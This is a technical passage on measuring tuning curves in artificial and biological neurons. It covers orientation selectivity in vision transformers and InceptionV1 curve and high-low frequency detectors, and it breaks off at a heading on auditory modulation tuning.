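Keeping only the most selective frequency can favour very weak responses. Suppose a unit's responses at four orientations are 12, 10, 8 and 10 at one frequency and 0.02, 0, 0 and 0 at another. After subtraction, the first curve has an index of 0.5 and the second an index of 1. Mohan and colleagues' procedure keeps the second, even though its responses are hundreds of times weaker. This could easily happen with sparse autoencoder features, which are zero for most inputs.

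Instead, physiologists usually pick the frequency that produces the strongest response. Ringach and colleagues did this, and excluded neurons whose firing rate never rose at least 5 spikes per second above a threshold set by their spontaneous activity. A similar minimum would prevent tiny responses from defining an artificial unit's curve.

Averaging over spatial frequencies avoids having to choose one, but it can mix orientation curves with different peaks. *Orientation Tuning Depends on Spatial Frequency in Mouse Visual Cortex* (Ayzenshtat, Jackson and Yuste, 2016) found that the preferred orientation of a neuron in mouse V1 shifted by an average of 23° when the stripes were coarser than it preferred and 19° when they were finer. *Emergent Orientation Selectivity from Random Networks in Mouse Visual Cortex* (Pattadkal, Mato and colleagues, 2018) found similar shifts in mice and in a model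 whose orientation tuning came from random connections.

Shifts of this size weaken the average only slightly. If two curves have the same height and shape but their peaks are 23° apart, the sum of their arrows is only 8% shorter than if the peaks coincided. If the peaks are 90° apart, the arrows cancel completely, and a unit that is selective at both frequencies appears to have no preference. Keeping only one frequency would give that unit a clean curve but hide the 90° change in its preference. Plotting the responses as a grid of orientation against frequency shows both the selectivity and the change, and needs no new data.

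The average also includes frequencies that may be too low for the image. The digital twins receive images 80 pixels wide and 60 high, and the lowest frequency is 0.01 cycles per pixel. At that frequency, vertical stripes complete only 0.8 of a cycle across the image, and horizontal stripes complete 0.6 of a cycle down it. As the phase changes, the average brightness of the image varies about twice as much with horizontal stripes as with vertical ones. A unit that responds nonlinearly to brightness could appear tuned to orientation for this reason alone.

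### Fitting a curve and measuring its width

The width of a tuning curve shows how far the stimulus can turn before the response drops substantially. Reading it directly from the measured points limits the precision to the spacing between orientations, so Mohan and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each selective unit:

r(θ) = b + A exp(κ[cos 2(θ − θ_pref) − 1])

This is a von Mises curve, a version of the bell curve that wraps around a circle. It peaks at θ_pref, where the exponential equals 1 and the response is b + A. The parameter b is the floor, and a larger κ makes the peak narrower.

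The half-width is the angle δ from the peak at which the exponential falls to ½. Taking logarithms gives κ(cos 2δ − 1) = −ln 2, and rearranging gives

δ = ½ arccos(1 − (ln 2)/κ)

For κ = 2, the expression in brackets is 0.653, its arccosine is 49.2°, and the half-width is 24.6°. *Cortical recurrence supports resilience to sensory variance in the primary visual cortex*, a study of cat V1, uses the same curve and half-width formula.

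A very broad curve may never fall halfway to b. Its lowest point is 90° from the peak, where cos 2δ is −1 and the exponential equals e^(−2κ). This is at most ½ only if κ ≥ (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35. Mohan and colleagues give the condition as κ ≥ ln 2, or about 0.69, and assign a half-width of 90° to any curve with a smaller κ. But at κ = ln 2 the half-width is only 45°. If their code uses the stated condition, it reports 90° for every curve whose true half-width is between 45° and 90°. They describe such fits as rare, so the effect on their overall results is probably small.

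For broad curves, the half-width also depends on whether "floor" means b or the curve's lowest point. At κ = 0.5, the half-width is 56° measured from b but 38° measured from the lowest point. At κ = 2, the difference is negligible.

Fits can also fail in ways that can't be detected from the half-width. Mazurek and colleagues show that an unconstrained fit may produce an extremely narrow peak on two points or a peak far higher than any measured response. They require the width parameter to be at least half the spacing between stimuli, limit the height, try several starting widths and keep the fit with the smallest error. They report a width only when tuning is statistically significant. The cat study also excludes neurons whose fitted curve explains less than 75% of the variance in their responses.

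Comparing widths across studies requires checking the height at which each was measured. Ringach and colleagues report a median half-width of 23.5° for macaque neurons, measured where the response falls to 71% of its peak. For a bell-shaped curve that falls to zero, the half-width at half the peak would be about 33°. *Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway* measures artificial units at the same 71% level, so its widths can be compared with the macaque widths without conversion.

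### Testing against shuffled orientations

Even a unit with no orientation preference almost never has an index of exactly zero, because any unevenness in its curve leaves some arrows uncancelled. Mohan and colleagues randomly reassign the orientation labels of each unit's responses to decide which units are selective. They recalculate the index at all five frequencies, keep the highest value and repeat the whole process many times. The p-value is the proportion of these shuffled results that are at least as high as the real one, with the real one included in the count. A unit counts as selective if p is below 0.05.

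Each shuffle must repeat the choice of frequency, because the real index is the best of five and a fair comparison must be too. If each shuffle used only one frequency, and the five curves were unrelated, a unit with no preference would have a 23% chance of passing (1 − 0.95⁵). A similar selection effect arises when studies select number-tuned neurons from a large population.

The p-value means something different here than in an animal experiment. Mazurek and colleagues calculate a sum of arrows for each trial and test whether the average over trials differs from zero, given how much the trials vary. A network gives the same responses on every trial, so there is no variation to compare the average with. *The Effect of Inclusion Criteria on the Functional Properties Reported in Mouse Visual Cortex* describes a similar safeguard that depends on noise, which is to identify a neuron's preferred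 grating from half of the trials and calculate its selectivity from the other half. In a network, the two halves would be identical. The nearest equivalent is to choose the frequency with one set of images and measure selectivity with another, such as gratings at different phases or on different backgrounds.

The shuffle test checks whether the order of the responses matters. If a unit's responses are unrelated to orientation, every order is equally likely, and the real one falls among the top 5% about 5% of the time. Mohan and colleagues use 2,048 features for each layer of each model, so about 100 would pass by chance if all of them responded to the gratings but none of their responses depended on orientation. A 5% pass rate in a layer is therefore no evidence of orientation tuning.

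Responses to neighbouring orientations are similar because the images are similar. Shuffling destroys this smoothness, so smooth curves pass the test too easily. A unit whose response is 10 + 0.001 cos 2θ has an index of 0.5 once its minimum is subtracted, and shuffled versions almost never come close, so the unit passes even though its response changes by only 0.02%. Smooth curves with arbitrary bumps can also pass more than 5% of the time. Comparing the units with randomly rotated axes of the same layer is a harder test, because the responses along those axes are smooth too.

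The test is also too strict for extremely sharp tuning. If a feature responds to only one of the 36 orientations, its index is 1, but so is the index of every shuffle, so the feature fails. A feature that responds to two neighbouring orientations has a p-value of at least 0.057, because shuffling puts the two responses next to each other that often. A feature therefore has to respond to at least three orientations to pass. With 5° steps this affects only very narrow curves, but with the 15° or 20° steps common in animal experiments it would exclude many ordinary neurons.

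### Orientation tuning in vision transformers

Mohan and colleagues tested eight families of vision transformers, with about 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters. They recorded at nine depths in each model, from the first layer to the last. Their comparison of training methods included OpenCLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and DeiT III, which learned to classify labelled photographs. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned to produce consistent outputs for different views of an image. MAE learned to fill in hidden patches, and AIMv2 learned to predict an image piece by piece.

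For each layer, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the layer's responses to 256 photographs. They first rotated each photograph by a random angle, because natural scenes contain more horizontal and vertical edges than diagonal ones, and the learned features might otherwise have reflected this bias.

They also measured how the layer as a whole represents orientation. Their representational similarity score (RSS) correlates the difference in orientation with the difference in the layer's activity across all pairs of gratings. A high score means that gratings with similar orientations produce similar activity. Rotating the layer's axes doesn't change the score, so unlike a tuning curve, it doesn't depend on the choice of unit.

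In most models, the RSS rose in the early layers and fell later. It was sustained to about 60% depth in the DINO models but had collapsed by 10% depth in AIMv2. In MAE, it was still rising at the last layer. The proportion of selective features was also highest in early layers. AIMv2 lost these features soonest, and MAE kept the most in its deep layers. DINOv3 had more selective features than DINOv2, but their tuning was broader.

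Layers retained information about orientation even when their RSS fell. Mohan and colleagues trained a linear readout to predict orientation from a weighted sum of a layer's activity, then tested it on gratings left out of training. It explained more than 95% of the variation in orientation at every layer of every model. The RSS presumably fell in the late layers because other properties of the image came to dominate their activity. A layer with few orientation-tuned units may therefore still represent orientation accurately.

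The macaque median, converted to half-height, and the ferret average both fall within the transformers' range of 15° to 40°. However, Mohan and colleagues' procedure is biased towards narrow curves. They measure the width at whichever of five frequencies has the highest index, and after subtraction a higher index generally means a narrower peak. The macaque experimenters measured the width at the frequency that best drove the neuron. Measuring each transformer unit at the frequency that best drives it might give broader curves.

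Training method made more difference than size. Within most families, the RSS followed almost the same course in small and large models once the researchers aligned them by relative depth. The exception was AIMv2, whose larger versions are wider but have the same 24 blocks. Their RSS curves differed considerably. Mohan and colleagues infer that widening a network's layers changes how it develops its representation of orientation, while adding layers does not. This is plausible, but only one family grew in width alone, so something else about AIMv2 could be responsible.

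The claim that training method matters more than data also needs some caution, because the models in the main comparison differ in both. Mohan and colleagues include one control for this. OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP are both trained to match images with captions but use different data, so comparing them isolates the effect of data for that method. The other methods have no such control. The comparison of patch sizes has a similar weakness, because the formula for the highest frequency gives finer gratings to models with larger patches.

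To see how orientation tuning develops, they followed the MLP neurons of one OpenCLIP model through training and compared them with those of the same network before training. The early layers settled quickly. Early and middle layers gained orientation-selective neurons, while the deepest layers gradually lost them.

The RSS was also useful for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for new tasks. Mohan and colleagues left the early blocks of six models unchanged, trained small additions to the later ones on nine visual tasks, and varied the block at which the additions began. Performance was best when the additions began at or near the depth where the RSS peaked. The RSS tracked performance better than eight other measures, including the selectivity index, the proportion of selective units and the tuning width. Three of the six models were DINOv3 models of different sizes,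 so the result needs testing on more model families.

All these findings come from full-contrast gratings, so they do not show whether a unit keeps its preferred orientation at lower contrast.

### Tuning in digital twins of mouse V1

*Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* compares eight digital twins trained on recordings from three freely moving mice. The twins differ in the design of the network that first processes the image, but each network outputs 108 numbers, which the paper treats as units. It measures their responses to 2,048 gratings, covering 16 orientations, 16 phases and eight frequencies.

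Most of the models had moderate orientation selectivity, with an index of about 0.30, and preferred coarse stripes of about 0.08 cycles per degree. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* describes both values as broadly compatible with mouse V1. The match in selectivity is hard to interpret because the study subtracts the lowest response before calculating the index. After this subtraction, a single bell-shaped peak would score at least 0.5, so a typical unit must have another kind of curve, such as one with several peaks or a dip. The study's minimum range for a curve, 0.000001, is also too low to exclude nearly flat units.

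The selectivity of individual units only weakly predicted how well the whole set represented orientation. Across models, the average selectivity index had a correlation of only 0.31 with the accuracy of a linear readout trained to sort gratings into eight groups by orientation. The contrast at which units reached half their maximum response had a much higher correlation, 0.83, with how well a readout could detect a faint target. The weak result for orientation is understandable, since a readout can combine many broadly tuned units into a precise estimate. Averaging over phase may also have hidden tuning that the readout could use.

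Models that predicted the mouse neurons better generally supported more accurate readouts, but there were clear exceptions. A simple convolutional network and SqueezeNet had nearly equal correlations with the recorded activity (0.527 and 0.533), yet the readout classified orientation correctly 78% of the time with the first and 61% with the second. The units' preferences for orientation, frequency, phase and contrast also varied between designs, even though all the models had the same training data and objective. Researchers who use a digital twin to study how V1 represents orientation would therefore need to check whether their findings hold in another twin that predicts the neurons equally well.

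## A full experiment: curve detectors in InceptionV1

Curve detectors are probably the best-studied neurons in InceptionV1, a convolutional network from 2014. In 2020, Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and others on OpenAI's Clarity team published a study of ten of them, all in mixed3b, the network's fifth layer. The study predates the use of sparse autoencoders on this network, so its units are single neurons. Later work on the same layer with other units has changed some of its conclusions.

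The team chose curves because many researchers doubted that neurons beyond the first layer track anything a person could describe. Most accepted that the first layer contains Gabor filters, which detect edges, and a curve is only a small step beyond an edge. Curves are also easy to draw, and the neurons that detect them are close enough to the input for the team to follow their weights back to the pixels. The network had learned only to label photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into categories, and nobody had trained it to find curves.

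Calling a neuron a curve detector can mean several things, and the team separated four claims:

- Causality: curves themselves make the neuron fire, and not something that tends to accompany curves in photographs. The evidence is optimized images and attribution, which traces a response back to the inputs that produced it.
- Generality: the neuron responds to many kinds of curve, with different radii, colours, brightnesses and textures. The evidence is drawn curves.
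- Purity: the neuron has no important second function. The evidence is mainly a large set of photographs that Cammarata labelled by hand.
- Family: the neurons together cover every orientation. The evidence is rotated photographs and, again, drawn curves.

Tuning curves bear directly on generality and family, but say little about purity.

### Rotating photographs

To test the family claim, the team rotated photographs that strongly activated the curve neurons and recorded how all the neurons responded at each angle. Plotting these responses on one pair of axes gives a joint tuning curve. Each neuron's curve was roughly bell-shaped around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron stopped firing, another started.

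The second part of that result matters more than the first. If an experimenter picks photographs because they strongly activate a neuron, almost any change to them will lower its response, so a peak at the starting angle is partly a result of the selection. But selection doesn't explain why a different neuron starts firing after a particular amount of rotation. *Zoom In* cites this shift from one neuron to another as evidence that the neurons detect rotated versions of the same thing.

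A curve must rotate 360° before it matches itself, while a grating needs only 180°. Ten neurons whose preferred orientations are spread evenly around the circle would therefore be tuned 36° apart. The selectivity index for gratings doubles the angle, but the index for curves has to use the angle itself, because doubling it would count a curve and the same curve rotated by 180° as one stimulus.

### Drawing curves

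Next, the team drew its own curves, varying orientation and radius together, and plotted each neuron's responses as a heat map over the two variables. The curves that activated a neuron most had an orientation and curvature similar to those in its optimized image. *Zoom In* gives the preferred radius as around 60 pixels.

Some of these simple drawings raised a neuron's response to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs, but some photographs may well produce responses this large too. The neuron studied most closely outputs zero about 89% of the time, and its positive responses follow an exponential distribution. This has a much longer tail than a normal distribution, under which no photograph would come close to 24 standard deviations. If the standard deviation covers all outputs, including the zeros, a response that far above the mean should occur at about two in a million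 image positions. ImageNet has over a million photographs, and mixed3b has hundreds of positions for each. Comparing responses to the drawings with the strongest responses to photographs would be more informative than counting standard deviations.

In the heat maps, the region of strong response was roughly a triangle, narrow for nearly straight curves and wide for tight ones. An arc of length ℓ and radius r turns through ℓ/r radians, so a 60-pixel arc turns through 14° at a radius of 240 pixels, 57° at 60 pixels and 115° at 30 pixels. A tight curve therefore contains pieces at many orientations, and one of them is likely to match the neuron's preferred orientation even if the curve as a whole is turned away. A complete circle contains every orientation. The width of a curve detector's orientation tuning thus depends on the radius of the test curves, so a half-width means little unless the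 radius is given with it.

The triangles had fine streaks, which the team called wisps, where barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could move the response by several standard deviations. The team concluded that curve detectors are fragile, and saw the same problem in edge detectors as early as the second layer. They suspected that worse cases exist, since they had varied only two properties and an image has thousands of pixels that could change.

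The streaks are a problem for anyone who plots a single tuning curve, because measuring every 5° would miss most of them and fitting a smooth curve would remove the rest. Averaging the responses to several copies of each drawing, each shifted or turned slightly, would recover the broad trend, and the spread among the copies would show how sensitive the neuron is to such small changes. Shifted copies would also help explain the streaks. The network discards some positions when it downsamples its feature maps, so a tiny shift can change which part of an edge lands on a position it keeps. If shifting a curve by one pixel, without turning it, changed the response as much as the streaks do, downsampling would be a likely cause.

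The team also varied whether the drawn shapes were filled in and whether they had colour, and concluded that the neurons are largely insensitive to such cosmetic properties. However, the optimized images have bright, opposite hues on the two sides of the curve, and *Zoom In* reports that the neurons prefer the two sides to differ in colour. These findings can both be true if the neurons are insensitive to the choice of colours but sensitive to the contrast between them. For example, a neuron may respond equally to a red arc and a blue arc on a grey background, but respond more to a boundary between red and blue.

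### Angles that turn into curves

Curve detectors respond weakly to straight edges within a narrow band of orientations, which makes sense because a straight edge is a curve with an infinite radius. But this response suggests they might fire for any shape containing an edge at the right angle. The team could not draw every shape, so they used corners, made of two straight lines, as a test case.

The heat maps for corners had two lines of activity instead of a filled triangle. As a corner whose sides differ in direction by 90° rotates, one side aligns with the neuron's preferred edge 45° before the whole corner faces the preferred way, and the other aligns 45° after. The neuron responds at both orientations and less in between. If the sides differ by only 30°, the two orientations are 30° apart. The lines met where the corner most resembled the preferred curve, and the response was strongest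 there.

The team then drew a series of shapes that changed gradually from corners to arcs. Each rounder shape produced a higher peak than the last, and the space between the two lines filled in until it became the familiar triangle. A single edge at the right orientation therefore explains only part of the response, which is strongest when the edge also bends by the right amount. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) later used drawn curves in *Curve Circuits* to compare these neurons with a network they had built by hand.

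### Radial plots and echoes

Heat maps take up a lot of space, so Cammarata devised a more compact plot for comparing whole families. In a radial tuning curve, the direction from the centre is the orientation of the stimulus, and the distance from the centre is the response. A neuron tuned to one orientation looks like a petal, and a family that covers all orientations looks like a complete flower, so a missing orientation leaves a gap. The plot shows only one value per orientation, so it hides the effect of radius, including the triangles.

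The team made radial plots for curve neurons in four consecutive layers. In the network's third layer, conv2d2, they found two types. One responds most strongly to several curves nested inside each other, and the other to a line with shorter lines sticking out of it like the teeth of a comb. The plots for both types had a main petal and a weaker one 180° away, which the team called an echo. Neurons in the next layer, mixed3a, still had echoes, but those in mixed3b did not.

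The echoes probably occur because a curve and its upside-down copy run in the same direction at their midpoints and differ only in which way they bend. A neuron that depends mostly on the edge's direction will respond to both. The echo disappears by mixed3b, which suggests that the later neurons depend more on the bend.

Photographs of curves more than 45° from the preferred orientation produced the most negative pre-activations in mixed3b, while straight lines and images without arcs tended to produce values near zero. A curve detector's inputs therefore suppress it when a curve bends the wrong way. This suppression doesn't appear in a radial plot of the output.

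The mixed3b plot also had two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom, so the ten neurons did not quite cover every orientation. The team pointed out that the layer also contains "double curve" neurons, each of which responds to curves in two orientations, and that these help fill the gaps.

### What one neuron does with photographs

To test the purity claim, the team focused on a single neuron, 3b:379, because the work involved a lot of manual labelling. The neuron's average pre-activation across the dataset was about −200, and its output was above zero in only 11% of cases. Most of those responses were weak.

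Cammarata then labelled over 800 images without seeing how strongly each one had activated the neuron. The sample included a fixed number of images from each 100-unit band of activation, so the rare strong responses were well represented. Cammarata sorted the images into four groups: curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images, and opposing curves, which were more than 45° from the preferred orientation. The groups separated clearly by activation, with curves at the top and opposing curves at the bottom.

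Between these extremes, many images activated the neuron although Cammarata had not labelled them as curves of either quality. The team examined these images using attribution, in which each mixed3a neuron's contribution to the pre-activation is its output multiplied by its weight. They computed optimized images from these contributions and found subtle curves in many of the photographs. Cammarata had trouble seeing such curves directly, partly because looking at hundreds of arcs had caused afterimages. The team suggested that the neuron may be better than a person at detecting curves.

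The attribution results are weaker evidence for purity than they look, because the neuron gets most of its input from earlier curve and line detectors. An image built from its strongest inputs will probably contain curves whatever the photograph shows. If a patch of fur activated several of those detectors, attribution would display it as a curve too. A better test would have several people mark curves in the photographs before seeing the neuron's responses or the attribution images.

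Counting images was also a poor way to measure purity. Strong responses are so rare that they barely appear in a plot of how often each activation occurs, so labelling errors among images that don't activate the neuron have a large effect. If someone mislabelled 1% of those images as curves, the errors would make up 0.9% of all images, which could be more than all the images that strongly activate the neuron. The team therefore did not report what proportion of all curves the neuron detects.

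Instead, they multiplied the size of each activation by how often it occurs. On this measure, a response of 500 that occurs once in 10,000 images counts as much as a response of 5 that occurs once in 100. The sum of these products is the neuron's expected activation, and curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of it. The team considers this figure conservative and thinks the remaining 45% comes from labelling errors or from noisy images that make the neuron misfire.

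A share of 55% shows that curves are the neuron's main stimulus, but does not rule out a substantial secondary one. The optimized images are some evidence against this, since they always showed curves, even when the team added a term that rewarded variety. Another stimulus is therefore unlikely to activate the neuron about as strongly, but a weak response to something common could still make up much of the other 45%. *Zoom In* similarly allows that the neurons may have other causes of firing if these are rare or weak.

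### A curve detector that detects cups

Neuron 4a:406, in the layer after mixed3b, shows how drawn curves can mislead. Its radial plot suggested that it detected upward-facing curves, but it also had confusing responses at two other angles. The team looked at the photographs that activated it, found the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, and concluded that it is better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions.

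This could explain the two extra angles. A circular rim seen from an angle forms an ellipse, with long, gentle arcs at the front and back and a tight bend at each end. A neuron that detects the whole ellipse might respond a little to any of these parts. If so, its responses to the drawn curves were real, but the curves were only pieces of its preferred stimulus. A natural follow-up would be to draw complete ellipses with different degrees of flattening, though few people would think of this without first seeing the cups.

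The team says this case requires judging which description fits best. Earlier layers mostly contain abstract shapes and later ones contain objects, and the transition happens in layer 4a.

### Filling the gaps with learned features

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton measured how features from a sparse autoencoder respond to the same kind of drawn curves. Mixed3b has parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and most of its curve detectors are in the branch with 5×5 filters. Gorton trained the autoencoder on that branch alone, with eight times as many features as the branch has neurons. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to orientations where the neurons' radial plot had gaps.

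Gorton also examined 3b:359, one of the double-curve neurons. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each of the two curves and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with a heavier penalty on activity. As the penalty rose, the maximum response of the third feature fell and those of the two single-curve features grew.

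The penalty would tend to produce this trend anyway. Representing a left-hand curve with two features, one double and one single, usually requires more total activity than representing it with one dedicated feature. A heavier penalty therefore favours separate features when the two curves seldom occur together, even if later layers use the combined signal. The result shows that the neuron's activity can be divided neatly into two curves, as superposition predicts, but does not establish that the network treats them separately.

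The new features show that the layer represents orientations that the ten neurons miss, so the family claim holds better for the layer than for the neurons the team made it about. But we can't conclude from a radial plot of neurons that a layer is insensitive to an orientation, since the missing detectors may be spread across neurons that look unrelated to curves.

The effect on purity is more mixed. The team had never claimed that double-curve neurons were pure, and the close match between some features and the original ten neurons supports the claim that those ten are. But if curve features are spread over several neurons, some neurons that look like detectors of other things must also carry information about curves, and testing only the obvious members of a family will not reveal them. Gorton's autoencoder may not have found them all either. When Gorton later trained autoencoders on all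 of mixed3b, even the most concentrated features had only about 80% of their positive weight in the 5×5 branch.

### One family or one continuous feature

Researchers have since found curve families without sorting neurons by hand. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, recorded mixed3b's activity for 32 versions of each image, made by combining 16 rotations with reflection, and trained a variant of the sparse autoencoder to predict the activity for all 32 versions from the activity for the original. This showed how each feature's pattern changes as the image rotates. The patterns for curve features repeated only after a full 360° rotation, while the pattern for a line feature repeated after 180°. The features also formed clusters that largely matched the families people had proposed. The method is designed to find features related by rotation, which biases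 it toward such families, but that design did not guarantee the difference between curves and lines.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports a similar family of curve features in a very different kind of network. Radial tuning curves for autoencoder features in the second layer of a vision transformer showed that each curve feature responded to a particular angle, and together they covered the full range. The evidence is thinner than for InceptionV1, since the study does not repeat the full set of tests for generality and purity. Position is a particular concern in these networks. The same study describes a first-layer feature that responds to L-shaped corners only when the corner fits inside a single patch of the image. A curve feature close to the input could have the same limitation, and moving drawn curves across the patch borders would reveal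 it.

The number of curve features may depend on the autoencoder as much as on the network. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) describes autoencoders trained on points from a circle, the simplest model of a property like orientation. When allowed more features, the autoencoder divided the circle into smaller arcs and gave each arc its own feature. Its score kept improving, though only slightly, for dozens of features. A feature that fills a gap between two curve neurons may therefore be one slice of a continuous range rather than a separate detector.

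It is unclear whether this happens in real networks. When Michaud and colleagues also let the points vary in distance from the centre, the autoencoders stopped dividing the range and extra features brought little benefit. Curve responses in photographs surely vary in strength as well as orientation, because some curves are clearer than others. They may therefore resemble this second case more than the first.

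Fel and colleagues favour the continuous account. They measured how a block of 16 learned directions responded to drawn curves. The block was active at every orientation, whereas single neurons and autoencoder features each responded to only a narrow range. They then split the block's response into harmonics, which are waves that repeat once, twice, three times or more as the curve makes a full turn. The first three harmonics accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The second harmonic is the same for a curve and a copy rotated by 180°. Fel and colleagues use this to explain why the responses of some families of curve neurons repeat every 180°, and it would also explain the echoes.

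To check that the higher harmonics were real, they replaced everything except the first harmonic with random noise of equal size and passed the result through the same block. The second and third harmonics then carried only 0.04% each, so noise can't explain the original ones.

Ordinary bell-shaped tuning might explain the harmonics, however. Evenly spaced neurons with identical bell-shaped tuning curves also produce a series of shrinking harmonics, and narrower tuning curves make the higher harmonics stronger. In the layer's raw response to the drawn curves, the second harmonic had 59% as much variance as the first. Bell-shaped tuning curves with a half-width of about 28° would give the same ratio. The match is only rough, because they would put the third harmonic at 25% of the first, compared with 39% in Fel and colleagues' figures. Even so, much of the harmonic structure may be another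 way of describing the bumps that Cammarata's team saw when they rotated photographs in 2020.

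## Varying frequency: texture boundaries in images and tones in sound

The orientation experiments mostly treated spatial frequency as something to fix or average over before plotting a curve, but some units respond to frequency itself. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes fifteen such neurons in mixed3a, the layer of InceptionV1 just before the curve detectors. Each responds when its part of the image has fine texture on one side and coarse on the other.

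### A family that nobody predicted

Curve detectors were easy to predict because physiologists had already found curve-selective cells in animals. Schubert and colleagues had no such reason to expect high-low frequency detectors, and noticed them while surveying the network's early layers. The optimized image for each neuron has a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, even when they added a term that rewarded variety. Many dataset examples show a sharp object in front of a blurred background, such as the mesh of a microphone or the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head. Others show a change of texture within one object, such as the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen.

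The photographs suggested a hypothesis but were a poor test of it, because a sharp object usually differs from its blurred background in colour and brightness too. The later sweep used parameters chosen to test the hypothesis. A standard set of gratings would probably not have revealed this family of neurons, since each grating has a single frequency throughout. Neuroscientists have since found similar two-part neurons in mouse visual cortex.

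### Rotating a boundary between two textures

Schubert and colleagues drew images with a fine texture on one side and a coarse texture on the other, then rotated them. Since the two frequencies could differ by any amount, they also varied the ratio between them, and plotted each neuron's responses against orientation and ratio. Each neuron responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen neurons covered the full 360°. The family is therefore equivariant to rotation, like the curve detectors.

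Varying the ratio of the two frequencies provides a check on the orientation tuning. Tuning measured with a single pair of frequencies might hold only for that pair, but if the preferred orientation stays the same as the ratio changes, the neuron is probably tuned to the boundary. As the ratio approaches 1, the two sides become identical and the boundary disappears, so the response should fade at every orientation. A neuron that stayed tuned near a ratio of 1 would be responding to something else that rotates with the image, such as the stripes within the texture. A single peak in 360° is further evidence against tuning to the stripes, which would produce a second peak 180° away.

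Brightness is harder to rule out with these two parameters. As with low-frequency gratings, a coarse side with only a cycle or so can be lighter or darker overall than the fine side, so a detector of light-dark edges could produce a similar plot. Reversing the contrast of every image would turn an edge detector's preferred orientation by 180° but leave a high-low frequency detector's unchanged. Schubert and colleagues do not report this test, but they traced the neurons' weights, which make the edge explanation unlikely.

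### From the weights to a second sweep

A high-low frequency detector could get its orientation by combining earlier neurons that already respond to texture boundaries at a particular angle, or by combining neurons that ignore orientation, with those for fine texture on one side and those for coarse texture on the other. To find out which, Schubert and colleagues examined the weights from conv2d2, the layer before mixed3a.

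The weights into one detector form a table with a row for each conv2d2 channel and a column for each position. A method called non-negative matrix factorization approximates this table as the sum of two simpler ones:

w(c, p) ≈ h(c) · s_h(p) + l(c) · s_l(p)

Here c is the channel and p is the position. The lists h and l, which all the detectors share, give the strength of each channel in each component and can't contain negative numbers. The maps s_h and s_l show where each component excites or inhibits a particular detector, so their values can be positive or negative.

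The channels in h seemed to prefer fine texture, and those in l coarse texture. The two maps were nearly mirror images, with one component exciting the detector where the other inhibited it. A uniform texture would therefore excite the detector on one side and inhibit it on the other, and the two effects would largely cancel.

The factorization returns two components because the experimenter asks for two, so it does not by itself show that they represent frequency. Optimized images of the components looked like generic fine and coarse textures, but each component might have responded mainly to one specific pattern. Schubert and colleagues therefore treated each component, a weighted sum of conv2d2 neurons, as a unit and ran a second sweep. Each image contained a single texture, with between one and ten cycles across the image, at various rotations. The responses depended on frequency and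 varied little with orientation. Averaged over orientation, one component's response was stronger at high frequencies and the other's at low frequencies, as predicted.

Averaging was safe here because the full plot had shown that orientation made little difference. The sweep supports the second way of building the detectors, in which their orientation comes from how unoriented components are arranged. One input, conv2d2 neuron 181, seems to be an exception because it responds to contrasts between textures and has spatial structure. But its weights follow the pattern of the high-frequency component, so the detectors probably use it as further evidence of fine texture.

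The high-frequency component also responds slightly to bright green and magenta, which a sweep of frequency and orientation could not have revealed. Schubert and colleagues suggest that this response is why those colours appear on the fine side of the optimized images.

InceptionV1 might make the two components look unusually distinct, because it passes the output of conv2d2 through a narrow bottleneck that works much like the factorization. But Schubert and colleagues found similar components in AlexNet and in versions of InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, some of which lack this bottleneck.

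The detectors appear at similar depths in four networks. Their depth, measured as the layer's number divided by the total number of layers, is about 33% in InceptionV1 and InceptionV4 and about 29% in AlexNet and ResNetV2-50. The agreement is only approximate, because AlexNet has just eight layers and a shift of one layer would change its figure by more than ten percentage points. For the three networks other than InceptionV1, the evidence comes from optimized images and weights rather than sweeps. AlexNet trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet has at least three candidate detectors, which suggests that the family does not depend on ImageNet's categories.

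In mixed3b, the neurons that use these detectors often respond similarly whichever side of the boundary has the fine texture. One detector of vertical boundaries gets strong excitation both from high-low frequency detectors with the fine texture on the left and from those with it on the right. Its response should therefore repeat every 180° as the texture boundary rotates, although each of these inputs has only one peak in 360°.

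### Tones, modulation and time

In sound, frequency is the number of vibrations per second, measured in hertz (Hz). A pure tone is a sound whose pressure varies as a sine wave, A sin(2πft), where f is the frequency. Measuring a neuron's response to tones of different frequencies gives its frequency tuning curve, the most common description of an auditory neuron.

Natural sounds also vary in loudness. In amplitude modulation, a slow wave controls the size of a faster one, called the carrier:

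s(t) = [1 + m sin(2πf_m t)] c(t)

The carrier is c(t), the modulation rate is f_m, and m sets how much the loudness rises and falls. If the carrier is white noise, which has equal energy at all frequencies, and f_m is 10 Hz, the result is a hiss that swells and fades ten times a second.

A modulation transfer function is a tuning curve that plots response against modulation rate. A photograph gives an InceptionV1 neuron only one value per position, but sound gives a unit a series of outputs over time, so the function has two versions. One plots how closely the output follows the modulation, rising and falling at the rate f_m, and the other plots the mean output. Suppose a unit's output swings between 0 and 2 at slow modulation rates but stays at 1 at fast ones. Its mean is always 1, so the curve of mean outputs would be flat, and the tuning would appear only in the first version. Another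 unit might have a steady output at every rate, highest at 50 Hz. Its mean is tuned, although its output never follows the modulation.

Physiologists measure how well a neuron follows a modulation with vector strength:

R = |Σ a(t) e^(2πi f_m t)| / Σ a(t)

where a(t) is the output at time t. This is the selectivity index for orientation with a different angle, the position within the modulation cycle. R is 0 if the output doesn't depend on that position and 1 if the unit responds at only one point in the cycle. The ratio that separates simple from complex cells in visual cortex is based on the same idea.

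### Modulation tuning in a network trained on natural sounds

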